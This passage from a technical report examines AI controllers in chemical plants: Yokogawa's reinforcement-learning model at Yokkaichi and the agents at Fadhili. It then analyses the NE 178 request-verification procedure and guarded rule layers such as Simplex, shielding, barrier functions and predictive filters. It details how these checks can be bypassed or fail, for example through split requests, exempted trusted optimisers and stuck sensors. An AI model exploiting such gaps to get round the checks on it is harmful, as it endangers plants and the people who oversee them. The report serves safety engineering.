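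### From simulator to direct control

Unlike the water rig, a column full of butadiene could not safely overflow or run dry during training, so Yokogawa built a simulator of the column from the plant's design information and trained the model there. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president, reports about 30 trials.

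The engineers then ran the model on the plant's past data to check whether its proposals were stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. This test can expose an absurd proposal but can't show the result of a reasonable one. If an operator set a valve to 40% and the model proposed 45%, the records show only what happened at 40%.

Next, the engineers fed the model live data but still kept it disconnected from the valves. They checked whether its output was stable and whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they found a proposal hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they returned the model to training. This review could remove dangerous behavior, but also some good proposals that people didn't understand.

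For the following six months, operators reviewed the model's valve settings and entered the ones they accepted by hand. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the system at a stage when people still made the final decision. It lists a year of data from the real plant as the test data and includes a requirement that the model's output stay within the equipment's permitted safety range.

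The advisory period was the first time anyone could see how the real column responded to the model's choices. At one proposal every 15 minutes, the model would have made about 17,500 proposals in six months. The companies haven't published how many the operators rejected or why, although that information would be the best available evidence of how often the model made mistakes. The operators may also have moved the valves less often by hand than the model does in direct control. If so, the model's moves can interact in ways that the advisory period would not have revealed.

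Finally, the engineers connected the model to the valves through CENTUM VP, the plant's existing control system. They kept the alarms and interlocks, added written limits on the model and planned what to do if it malfunctioned. Operators could switch the model off and return to conventional operation.

Japan also has a guideline for assessing AI in plant safety. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a revision clarified how these assessments relate to conventional hazard studies. The assessment was not entirely independent, because two managers who worked on the project, one from Yokogawa and one from JSR, had served on the committee that wrote the guideline.

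### The field test and the years since

The model controlled the valves for 35 days without interruption, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Before the run, ENEOS Materials had set its minimum length at 30 days. The run ended because the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. All the product met its specification, and no operator took over.

This was a good result for a first attempt, but it doesn't show that quality improved. The Yokogawa vice president wrote that the column had already met its specification except during brief upsets, and that quality during the test matched that of an average period of normal operation. The test also ran only in winter and was far too short to reveal rare failures.

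Operators were uneasy about the model, although it ran without interruption. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop it. It was moving the valves in ways they had not considered. They evidently left it on, and their caution may have been unnecessary, but a right to stop the model protects the plant less if operators feel they must ask first. The companies don't say whether operators needed permission.

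After the maintenance shutdown, the model ran for most of another year, through a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam use than under manual control, but a footnote limits the comparison to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam had been, for example, 30% of the column's total, the total would have fallen by 12%. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* repeats the 40% without this qualification. Neither company has published the baseline period or the amounts of steam, so readers can't work out the saving for the whole column.

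Yokogawa's accounts of the model are also hard to reconcile. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa calls the model robust because it could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. In the later interview article, Yokogawa writes that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022. Both statements can be true if the old model would still have worked but the engineers chose to replace it. In that case, the 35-day test and the year-long record mostly concern different versions.

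A new version of the model needs its own checks. At most ten weeks passed between the end of the field test and the start of the new version, so a model revised using that test's results can't have gone through another six months of advisory use. The companies have not described the shorter procedure they used instead.

Sakura said in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model. That is much stronger evidence of durability than the original 35 days. It would be stronger still if we knew how often operators switched the model off, how often it reached a written limit, and how many times engineers replaced it.

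### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, runs a larger installation at its Fadhili gas plant. Natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, known as acid gases. In an acid gas removal unit, the natural gas typically rises through a tower while an amine solution flows down and absorbs the acid gases. Steam heats the used solution in a second tower to drive them off, and pumps return the amine to the first. Circulating less amine saves steam and electricity, but circulating too little leaves poisonous, corrosive hydrogen sulphide in the gas.

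Yokogawa (2025) reported that several FKDPP agents, each a program with its own learned policy, now control this unit directly. The company trained them on a simulator, evaluated their reliability and connected them to the plant's CENTUM VP system. It introduced them in three phases, giving them more sections of the unit to control until they controlled the core process.

Yokogawa reported initial reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, along with a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions. Its detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the October 2025 announcement, and the company did not give the number of agents, the length of the trial or the baseline.

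The amine and steam figures may largely reflect one saving. If "amine use" means the amount circulated, and each litre still needs the same steam, pumping 12% less amine also cuts steam by 12%. More importantly, neither company reported how much hydrogen sulphide remains in the treated gas, though Aramco presumably measures this continuously. A unit can always save steam by cleaning the gas less thoroughly, so the saving is hard to assess without that figure.

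Several agents can make changes that are acceptable individually but not together, a risk that Yokkaichi's single model did not have. Suppose the gas needs 85% of the unit's normal absorbing capacity. One agent cuts the amine flow by 10%, which leaves 90% of the capacity. Another cuts the steam, which reduces the amine's ability to absorb acid gas by 10%. Either change alone leaves enough capacity, but together they leave only 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Yokogawa describes the agents as coordinated, while Gopalakrishnan said they complement each other and also work independently. Neither explained how the agents avoid such a combination.

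*AI agency*, a trade-press account in Engineer Live, adds that engineers used the simulator to test how the agents behaved near operating boundaries, and that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained fully intact. Neither account mentions a period in which Fadhili's operators entered the agents' proposals by hand. There may have been one, but there is public evidence of a full staged introduction only for Yokkaichi.

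### Written limits and learned limits

The companies have described the safeguards only in general terms:

| Safeguard | Yokkaichi | Fadhili |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits on the model's output | In place, values unpublished | Not reported |
| Control-system alarms | Existing alarms kept | Not reported separately |
| Interlocks | Existing interlocks kept | Existing interlocks kept |
| Emergency shutdown | Works alongside the control system | Not reported separately |
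| Learned limits | Penalties in the reward, formula unpublished | Behaviour near boundaries tested in a simulator |
| Operator can switch the model off | Yes | Not reported |

The program learns limits through its reward. Gopalakrishnan explained that engineers define boundaries for the controlled quantities and penalise the program during training as it moves away from the desired outcome. Like DeepThermal's weighted costs, this penalty discourages the program from crossing a boundary but does not prevent it from doing so.

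Yokkaichi's staff say the model keeps the column's level within 5% of its target, and they would like to narrow that margin to about 2%. The 5% margin appears to reflect how the model was trained and how well it performs. The companies don't say whether a written rule takes over when the level goes outside that margin.

Written limits on the valves can't keep a column's level safe on their own, because a small mismatch between inflow and outflow accumulates. Suppose the base of a column can hold 10 cubic metres and is half full. If 20 cubic metres flow in each hour and 22 flow out, the level falls from 50% to 30% in an hour, even though both valves may be well within their permitted ranges. Only a check on the level itself, such as an alarm or an interlock, will catch this.

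Sakura said that the model "was never the only safety barrier". That is true of Yokkaichi by the companies' account, but there are probably fewer independent barriers than listed safeguards, because CENTUM VP carries both the model's commands and the alarms, and also includes interlocking functions. When a hazardous command passes through the ordinary control system, the counting rule in IEC 61511 allows credit for only one further safeguard in that system. Any other protection has to come from separate equipment, such as the emergency shutdown system.

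In the government document of 2021, the Liaison Council lists a requirement that another learned recommender, developed by ENEOS Corporation and the software company Preferred Networks, indicate when the plant is operating outside the conditions covered in training. The document's entry on Yokkaichi does not mention this safeguard. Such a warning would be useful there, because the model was trained in a simulator and now operates under changing weather, feedstock and equipment conditions. The companies at Yokkaichi may have added one since, but they have not reported it.

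If operators switch the model off, they return to a column that no conventional controller could run satisfactorily, so the fallback is partly a person who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes. The staff who did this before 2022 had constant practice, but an operator hired since then may have had very little. Yokkaichi's plan for a malfunction depends on staff keeping this skill, and the companies have not said how often operators practise it.

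## A standard procedure for checking requests from outside the control system

Google, Trane and ENEOS Materials each worked out with their partners how a recommendation should enter the control system. NAMUR, the process industry's association of automation users, has published a common procedure for this, called Verification of Request, in its recommendation NE 178. The procedure is the same whether the request comes from a learned recommender, a conventional optimisation program or an engineer in another office.

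### Software that could read but not write

Plant automation traditionally forms a pyramid, with sensors and valves at the bottom, then programmable controllers, then the operators' control screens, and production-management software at the top. Pakala and Diedrich explain in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept using Pro-Active Asset Administration* that these levels are tightly coupled, so adding new technology can mean changing equipment and software at all of them.

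NAMUR's solution was the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), which it first presented in 2016 and set out in recommendation NE 175 in 2020. NOA leaves the pyramid unchanged and adds a second data channel. NAMUR designed this channel to have no effect on the automation system, so existing plants can use it too. Monitoring and optimisation software runs in a separate domain, and a "data diode" lets plant data out to it but nothing back in.

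This left no agreed way for the optimisation software to apply its results. If a program calculated that a stirrer should run at 700 revolutions per minute (rpm), someone had to type in the number. Giving the program direct write access would have saved that work, but anyone who broke into the program could then have changed the plant's settings.

Yokogawa's *Verification of Request*, an undated company blog post, describes three demonstrations from 2017 and 2018 in which outside software assessed a valve, a flow meter and a pH sensor. The software sent its findings back through an early version of the guard, but they appeared only as advice on the operator's screen. No plant had yet used a complete arrangement of this kind commercially.

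### The steps of NE 178

In *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System for Secure and Plausible Control*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) implemented all the steps of NE 178 on one industrial computer and connected it to a modular laboratory plant. NAMUR fixes the order of the steps but leaves the details of each to whoever builds the system. One request in the laboratory was to set a stirring motor to 700 rpm.

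The sender first proves its identity with a digital certificate and a password. The system looks up which settings that sender may change, then checks the request against true-or-false conditions written by the plant owner.

The next step, called mapping, translates the request into control-system commands. The sender asks only for a "motor speed configuration" on a named unit. A table inside the plant supplies the setpoint's address and limit, here 2,000 rpm. The sender never learns the address, which helps protect the plant's know-how. This protection is one purpose of NE 178, according to a summary published by the trade fair Valve World Expo.

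The translated request then waits in a queue that is sorted by priority and survives a power cut. When the request reaches the front, the acceptance step checks whether the plant is ready for the change. The last check calculates the value to be written and compares it with the limit. It has to come last because a request can be relative to the current value. "Raise the speed by 30%" gives 1,950 rpm if the motor is running at 1,500, which is within the limit, but 2,080 if it is running at 1,600, which is over it.

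If every check succeeds, the software writes the new setpoint. The sender receives feedback on the request's progress, and the system logs each result.

| Step | Example conditions in the laboratory | Request the system rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Known sender with permission for this setting | One from an unknown user, and one from an operator without permission |
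| Request verification | Description, equipment and new value filled in, priority above zero | One with no description |
| Mapping | The table has an entry for this type of request | One of an undefined type |
| Propagation (the queue) | None | None (tested with an empty queue) |
| Acceptance | Key staff present, unit available and idle, no warnings | One made while key staff were absent |
| Mapping verification | Motor speed at most 2,000 rpm | One with a value outside its range |

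All eight tests, including the valid request for 700 rpm, gave the expected result. They confirm that each check can work, but one valid request is far too few to estimate how often the system would block valid requests.

The example conditions also check very little. Those for request verification confirm only that the form has been filled in. The conditions set a maximum speed for the motor but no minimum, so a request for 0 rpm would pass. In some reactors, a stopped stirrer lets unmixed ingredients build up dangerously. Zhao and colleagues offer these rules only as samples for plant owners to replace. NE 178 provides a place for a minimum speed, but an engineer still has to recognize that one is needed.

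### All or nothing

If one of the changes in a request fails, the system rejects the whole request. One of the laboratory's example rule sets shows why. Two pumps supply materials A and B in a ratio of 1 to 3, and their power must stay below 20 and 30 kW respectively. Suppose flow is proportional to power, the pumps are running at 8 and 24 kW, and an optimiser asks for 50% more of both materials. That takes 12 and 36 kW, and only pump A's new value is within its limit. If the system changed only pump A, the ratio would become 12 to 24, or 1 to 2, and the product would be wrong even though both pumps were within their limits. Clipping one of the heated tank's two settings caused the same kind of problem.

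A 20% increase, to 9.6 and 28.8 kW, would have passed, but the system does not search for it, so that improvement is lost. The sender has to try again with little help from the feedback. In the laboratory, a request with a forbidden value produced a message that it had failed mapping verification, but the message did not mention the limit. A learned recommender could therefore propose 36 kW every five minutes and fail every time, unless its engineers also gave it the limits.

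Keeping plant details out of the feedback is harder than it looks. For example, the laboratory's message for a failed acceptance check stated that key personnel were not present, which would be useful to an attacker who had taken over the optimisation software.

Even if the procedure rejects changes as a group, the plant may carry out only some of the changes in an accepted group, because software writes the new values one after another and the connection can fail in between. Pakala and Diedrich assume that every write succeeds, and neither they nor Zhao and colleagues describe how to undo the first change if the second fails.

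### One request on a water tank

Pakala and Diedrich followed a draft of NE 178 in a demonstration on a water tank simpler than the heated one described earlier. A pump fills the tank through an inlet valve, and an outlet valve drains it. The basic controller closes the inlet and opens the outlet when the level is one unit below its maximum. It opens the inlet and closes the outlet when the level is one unit above its minimum. With limits of 20 and 100, for example, the level moves back and forth between 21 and 99.

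In the demonstration, an outside program receives information that the water supply has to be shut off and sends the plant a request to close the inlet valve. The plant accepts the request only if the tank level is above the midpoint of its limits, here 60, so that the tank holds a reserve in case the supply never returns.

The program uses its certificate to obtain an access token, then sends a request with a description, a time and a high priority. A server confirms that the program is allowed to make this request. There are only two types of request, to close the inlet valve or to open it. The server turns the description into "valve 0041, closed" and passes it to another server, which finds the address of that valve's switch in the control system. Nobody has to be present for this change, so the software accepts it automatically.

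It then reads the water level. If the level is 75, it closes the inlet valve and then immediately the outlet valve, and the program receives confirmation. If the level is 45, it rejects the request and leaves both valves alone. The program never communicates directly with the server that operates the valves. All three keep a record of the messages they exchange.

The midpoint rule is easy to review, but it would cause many rejections. If the tank fills and drains at steady rates, the level is below 60 half the time, so a request that arrives at a random moment has an even chance of being rejected. Rejection might be right if the supply is only being interrupted for maintenance. But if the incoming water is contaminated, the rule keeps the inlet available for it in order to protect the reserve, despite the request's high priority.

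The basic controller can also reverse an accepted request. If the level is exactly 99 when both valves close, the next reading makes the controller open the outlet. The tank drains to 21, and the controller reopens the inlet. Pakala and Diedrich do not describe a command that would stop the controller from doing this. A working plant would need either such a command or a way to send the request to the controller instead of directly to the valves.

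### Where the checks are weak

NE 178 works best against an unauthorised sender, a plant in the wrong state or a forbidden value, because software can look up the relevant facts when the request arrives. It is weaker against well-formed but bad requests from an authorised sender, which are what a faulty learned recommender would usually send. Zhao and colleagues exempt an optimiser from the first step if it is installed on the checking computer, because they consider it trusted. That step also limits which settings a sender may change, so a recommender installed there would escape this limit too.

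The all-or-nothing rule protects the plant only within a single request. If the optimiser sends the two pump changes separately, the plant executes pump A's change, rejects pump B's and makes the wrong mixture. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving linked requests the same priority so that they run consecutively, but the first still takes effect if the second fails. A written rule on the ratio would force the optimiser to send both changes in one request. Foreseeing every damaging sequence of individually acceptable steps is harder, and later experiments on a simulated distillation column measured the harm such sequences can do.

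Requests can also become outdated before the plant acts on them. The sample request for 700 rpm carried a creation time of 19:00:00, but the system received it at 19:13:28, probably because someone typed a round number. None of the published conditions limits a request's age. A change calculated for plant conditions 13 minutes earlier would be harmless in some processes and badly wrong in others.

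Even a fresh request can pass the check and cause a problem later if its effects are slow. The tank software checks the level at the moment of the request, which is enough because it also closes the outlet. If the outlet stayed open and the level fell by one unit per second, a request at 61 would pass, and the tank would reach its minimum 41 seconds later. An earlier design by Azarmipour and colleagues used a digital twin to validate requests. Zhao and colleagues object that this requires a separate model for each case, but without some prediction of how the plant will behave, a check can only test the plant's current state. The rule layers covered next are based on such predictions.

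The tank check also shares its level sensor with the basic controller. If the sensor sticks at 75 while the true level is 30, neither will detect the error, as happened with the alarms at Buncefield.

### Acceptance without a person

According to Pakala and Diedrich, the draft of NE 178 directs plants to automate acceptance where they can and to avoid human involvement. The cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC instead lean towards human review of recommendations.

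Workload is a good reason to automate, as Google's operators found. A recommender that sends a request every five minutes sends 288 a day, and at 30 seconds each, an operator would need 2.4 hours a day to approve them. Software also applies the same conditions at any hour.

An automatic check can use only the data connected to it, so the plant loses the operator's knowledge of its equipment. The laboratory system requires key staff to be present, but it checks this by reading a yes-or-no value from the control system, and a person can be on site without knowing that a request has arrived.

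A plant could require operator approval for some requests and accept others automatically. The acceptance rules could include operator approval as a condition, written in the same format as the condition that staff are present. A plant could require approval for a new recommender's first months, much as Yokkaichi did, and then drop the requirement for types of request that operators had never had reason to refuse. That seems safer than automating acceptance from the first day.

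### Adoption so far

NE 178, which NAMUR lists with a date of 10 March 2025, is a recommendation. The detailed specification that would let products from different manufacturers work together is still in preparation. Weber's *The next consistent step for NOA* reports that in June 2024 NAMUR and the German industry association ZVEI chose PROFIBUS & PROFINET International (PI), which maintains widely used industrial communication standards, for this work. According to Weber's *NOA Cooperation Kicks Off*, the partners also plan a pilot plant, which they will use to develop test scenarios and then certification tests.

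Progress has been slow. ifak's *NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) Workshop in Mannheim* reports that a joint working group on NOA first met on 2 and 3 December 2025 to plan the specification and testing for 2026. On 12 December, nine months after NAMUR published NE 178, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Call for Experts* (2025) invited members to join a new group specifically on Verification of Request. In April 2026, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International exhibited NOA at the Hannover trade fair and reported progress to its members, but its public summary gives no details.

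Zhao and colleagues mention proprietary products from ABB and Emerson, but write that industry has not yet fully implemented the NE 178 procedure. Neither their demonstration nor the one on the water tank used a learned recommender. Plant operators entered the laboratory's requests by hand because the connection to cloud software was unfinished. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI could one day generate such requests automatically, but knew of nobody who had tried this in a modular plant.

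## Rule layers with a mathematical guarantee

Researchers have developed four kinds of rule layer that, unlike the published checks for NE 178, look ahead to a request's effects: the Simplex architecture, shielding, control barrier functions and predictive safety filters. Each comes with a proof that the plant will stay within its limits if certain assumptions hold.

A rule may need to act before a limit is reached, as the example of a large open tank shows. The tank has a floor area of 10 m², the water is 4 m deep, and the limit is 5 m. Water flows out at 2 m³ per minute, and a recommender recommends an inflow of 6 m³ per minute. The level therefore rises 0.4 m per minute and reaches 5 m after 2.5 minutes. If a rule orders the inlet valve to close only then, and the valve closes steadily over 3 minutes, the inflow exceeds the outflow for the first two of those minutes. Another 4 m³ accumulates,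 and the level peaks at 5.4 m.

Lowering the rule's threshold to 4.6 m would prevent this, but only for an inflow of 6. The valve cuts the inflow by 2 m³ per minute every minute, so if it starts closing at an inflow q above 2, the level goes on rising by

$$r=\frac{(q-2)^2}{40}$$

metres. From an inflow of 4, the extra rise is only 0.1 m, and a threshold of 4.6 m would waste space in the tank. From an inflow of 8, it is 0.9 m, and the same threshold would be far too high.

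### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory whose researchers had found a better processing sequence and proved it on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control program had left, and the last attempt to change the program had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. They designed Simplex to let a plant try a new controller that might contain errors.

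Simplex pairs a new, complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a decision module chooses between them. In a plant with a learned recommender, the recommender is the complex controller and the simple one is the fallback. The usual protection, several computers that vote, does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the process fails.

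The decision module relies on a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it respects every limit. A set of admissible states is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from any of them, keeps the plant in that set from then on. On the tank, the fallback controller closes the valve, so a state is recoverable if the level plus r is at most 5 m. With an inflow of 6, states are recoverable up to a level of 4.6 m.

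The module has to switch before the plant leaves this set. The check in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple one then took over. Suppose the module checks the tank once a minute. At 4 m, another minute brings the level to 4.4 m and closing the valve adds 0.4 m, so the module lets the recommender continue. At 4.4 m, the same sum gives 5.2 m, so the fallback controller takes over and the level peaks at 4.8 m. More frequent checks would let the water come closer to the limit.

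The module rejects a command if it might lead to instability and otherwise accepts it, without judging whether the command is a good one. Sha sets out this principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* and gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. The 777's sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a simpler controller, based on the older Boeing 747's, can handle.

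In an early demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited an audience to rewrite the software balancing a pendulum and insert any bugs they liked. The new software could improve the control but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied Simplex to thin-film deposition on semiconductor wafers, which is much closer to running a chemical plant than balancing a pendulum is.

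The guarantee holds only if the fallback controller works from every state in the recoverable set, the measurements are accurate, and the fallback controller and decision module both run in every control cycle. Sha adds that a fault in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the fallback controller or the decision module, which is a reason to run the recommender on a separate computer.

Few of the plants described so far could meet these conditions. BCOOLER's fallback controller took over after the plant had exceeded a limit by more than the allowed tolerance, while Simplex has to act before that happens. For Yokkaichi, nobody has published a set of states from which an operator working by hand can always recover the column.

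Engineers also have to decide when the recommender may resume control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module hands control back once the system is safe and stable. If the tank's module did this as soon as the level fell below 4.4 m, the recommender would request 6 again and the valve would keep opening and closing. With a return level of 3.5 m, the valve would do this much less often. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the quality of the switching depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable set. If they can prove recovery only from a small part of it, the fallback controller will take over unnecessarily, and each unnecessary switch is a false block.

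### Shielding: working out the permitted actions in advance

A shield is a table of the safe actions in every state, computed before the plant runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The inlet valve is either open or closed, and lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

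The engineers write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step". They also write a coarse model of everything the tank might do. A program then treats control as a game in which, each turn, an opponent picks any behaviour the model allows and the controller picks a valve position. The program finds every state from which the controller can keep meeting all the requirements indefinitely, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

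For the hot-water tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could enter and none leave. A tank at 93 litres would then reach 99, but one at 94 could reach 100. If the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. The program derived the numbers 93 and 4, which were not in the requirements, from a game with 602 states, in less than a second.

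Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks as little as possible, forbidding an action only when some tank that fits the model could break a requirement after it. The shield can still block safe actions, because the model may allow behaviour that the real tank never shows. For example, if at least half a litre a second always flows out of the real tank, opening the valve at 94 litres is safe, but the shield will forbid it until someone corrects the model.

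The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the plant can do. In the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller, so the proof does not cover it. If a pressure surge pushes in 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow after the shield lets the valve open at 93 litres.

Shields also grow quickly with the size of the plant. Five measurements, each divided into 100 levels, give 10 billion combinations, even without counting valve positions or timers. The method therefore best suits a few on-off decisions with lasting effects. BCOOLER's choice of how many chillers to run might have been a good candidate, because a chiller that had just stopped could not restart for two hours.

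*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes much of the work by generating the model automatically. This is possible because its test environments are small grid worlds that exist only as programs. For a chemical plant, engineers would still have to write the model or derive it from a simulator, and then check it against the equipment.

### Control barrier functions: slowing down near a boundary

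Instead of listing states, a control barrier function measures how far the plant is from its limit and restricts how quickly that distance may shrink. The function, h, is positive inside the permitted range, zero at the boundary and negative outside. For the large tank, h is the gap between the water and the limit, or 5 minus the level. In the overview by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, every action u in state x must satisfy

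$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes, and α is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The plant may therefore approach the boundary quickly when it is far away, more slowly when it is near, and not at all once it is there. h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available action meets this condition. If h also has a nonzero slope at the boundary, any suitably smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the plant inside its limits.

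Suppose the tank's engineers let the gap shrink by at most 20% a minute. The gap shrinks by (q − 2)/10 metres a minute, so the condition becomes

$$q\le 2+2h$$

At 4 m, the gap is 1 m and the highest permitted inflow is 4. If the rule recalculates the inflow once a minute and the recommender keeps asking for 6, the tank fills like this:

| Minute | Level (m) | Gap (m) | Highest permitted inflow (m³/min) |
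|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4.20 | 0.80 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 4.36 | 0.64 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 4.49 | 0.51 | 3.02 |
| 10 | 4.89 | 0.11 | 2.21 |

The gap shrinks by 20% every minute, so the level approaches 5 m but never reaches it. The slow valve can keep up because the rule never requires it to cut the inflow by more than about 0.4 m³/min in any one minute.

Ames and colleagues change the requested action as little as possible. At 4 m, a request for 3 passes unchanged and a request for 6 becomes 4. On this tank, the filter is a selector that passes on the lower of the request and the limit. An engineer could write it as "inflow may exceed outflow by 2 m³ per minute for each metre of space left", which a reviewer can check as easily as a fixed maximum. For a reactor with ten interacting measurements, h may be a long formula that few people on site can review.

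*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as finding a valid h when the available actions are limited. Using one is comparatively easy. Ames and colleagues start from an evasive manoeuvre and define h as the smallest gap the plant would reach while carrying it out. If the manoeuvre is to close the tank's valve and the inflow is above 2, h is 5 minus the level minus r. This is zero exactly at the edge of the recoverable set that Simplex uses.

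### Predictive safety filters: requiring a safe way out

A predictive safety filter accepts an action only if it can find a complete plan that starts with that action and ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set this up as an optimisation much like MPC, except that the filter looks for the plan whose first move is closest to the request instead of the cheapest plan:

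$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_L-u_0\rVert$$

$$x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_N\in S$$

Here u_L is the recommender's request and u_0 is the action the equipment receives. The model f predicts each state from the one before. Every state must stay within the limits X and every action within U. After N steps, the plan must end in S, a set of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the large tank, S could contain the states in which the level is at most 5 m and the inflow is no more than the outflow.

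With one decision a minute, the filter accepts an inflow of 6 when the water is at 4 m, because the level would peak at 4.8 m if the valve were closed a minute later. At 4.4 m, another minute at 6 would lead to 5.2 m, so the filter lowers the inflow to about 5.1 over the next minute, the highest value from which the valve can still stop the water at 5 m. The barrier rule reduced the inflow to 4 at the start, and Simplex shut the valve completely. The predictive filter interferes less than either but has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

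If the filter finds no new plan at some step, it can follow the rest of the previous one. After the first step of a 20-step plan, the remaining 19 steps still lead to S, where the known controller takes over. Wabersich and Zeilinger use this fallback to extend the guarantee beyond the planning horizon.

The model is never exact, so the filter tightens the limits further at each later step of the plan. In a test on a simulated pendulum, the last of 20 steps could use only about 62% of each limit. The filter guarantees with at least a chosen probability that the system stays within its limits at all times, provided the model's errors stay small enough with that probability.

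The task was to swing the pendulum upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. The learner succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds in all, and never broke a limit, whereas the same learning method without the filter did. The filter intervened less often as the model became more accurate.

BCOOLER's rejection test also used forecasts, but these were learned, and the test had no mathematical guarantee. In the language-model experiment described next, a forward-simulation gate also predicts a proposal's effects before accepting it.

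### How the guarantees fail

Suppose someone closes a valve downstream of the large tank, and no meter measures the outflow. The barrier rule still uses an outflow of 2. It allows an inflow of 4 at first, and the level passes the 5 m limit after about three and a half minutes. Above the limit, h is negative, so the rule keeps cutting the inflow, and the level gradually approaches 6 m. If the outflow fell only to 1.5, the level would settle at 5.25 m.

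Ames and colleagues point out that their condition drives a plant back towards the permitted range if noise or model errors push it out. The tank's level recovers in this way after a brief disturbance. If the disturbance lasts, the level stays too high by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied how well the method works when the model is slightly wrong. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to tighten the condition enough to cover any disturbance up to a stated size. This can reduce the plant's usable capacity. If the engineers assume that the outflow might stop at any time, the highest safe inflow becomes 2h. At 4 m that is 2 m³ per minute, the same as the normal outflow,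 so the tank can never fill above 4 m in normal running. The plant would lose a fifth of the tank's permitted depth, which would probably cost more than a flow meter on the outlet.

A faulty level gauge defeats the rule more directly. If the gauge sticks at 4 m, the rule permits an inflow of 4 indefinitely and the water passes the limit after five minutes. If it reads 0.3 m low, the level approaches 5.3 m. IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction factor that engineers can claim for a filter in the ordinary control system to 10, and a proof does not raise that limit.

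Some model errors do little harm. If sediment or internal equipment reduces the tank's effective area from 10 to 8 m², the gap shrinks by 25% a minute instead of 20%, and the level still never reaches 5 m. Damage to the equipment is usually worse. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a plant behaves, so that the original Simplex design may no longer work. For example, if a worn inlet valve lets in 3 m³ per minute even when shut, the level rises by 0.1 m a minute and none of the four designs can stop it.

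A barrier rule can also require more than a working valve can deliver. Suppose the engineers want to fill the tank faster and let the gap shrink at a rate of twice its current size per minute. The request for 6 then passes unchanged until the water reaches 4.8 m. From there the valve would have to close much faster than it can, and the level peaks at 5.2 m. Ames and colleagues extend their method to cases like this, where a command changes the limited quantity only after a delay. The extension also restricts how quickly that quantity's approach to its limit may speed up.

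Slow updates have a similar effect. Even under the cautious 20% rule, an inflow of 4 held for five minutes brings the water exactly to the limit. Google's cooling system and BCOOLER both sent new settings every five minutes. A barrier rule for a tank that fills this fast has to run in a faster layer, close to basic control.

Sometimes the rules permit no action. Suppose the pump that feeds the tank overheats at flows below 3 m³ per minute. When the level is above 4.5 m, the barrier rule requires an inflow of less than 3 m³ per minute, so no inflow satisfies both rules. The gap h is therefore not a valid control barrier function for this plant, even though the rule works normally at 4 m. Building a shield would expose the conflict before the plant starts, because the controller cannot win the game unless it is allowed to stop the pump.

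Predictive filters can also fail to find a solution, even if their limits are consistent. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) note that small deviations from the model can cause this failure in their earlier filter. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution because it allows the plant to break a limit temporarily. It then steers the plant back to states in which the original filter works. This is much better than a filter that returns no answer, but the plant may be outside its limits during the recovery.

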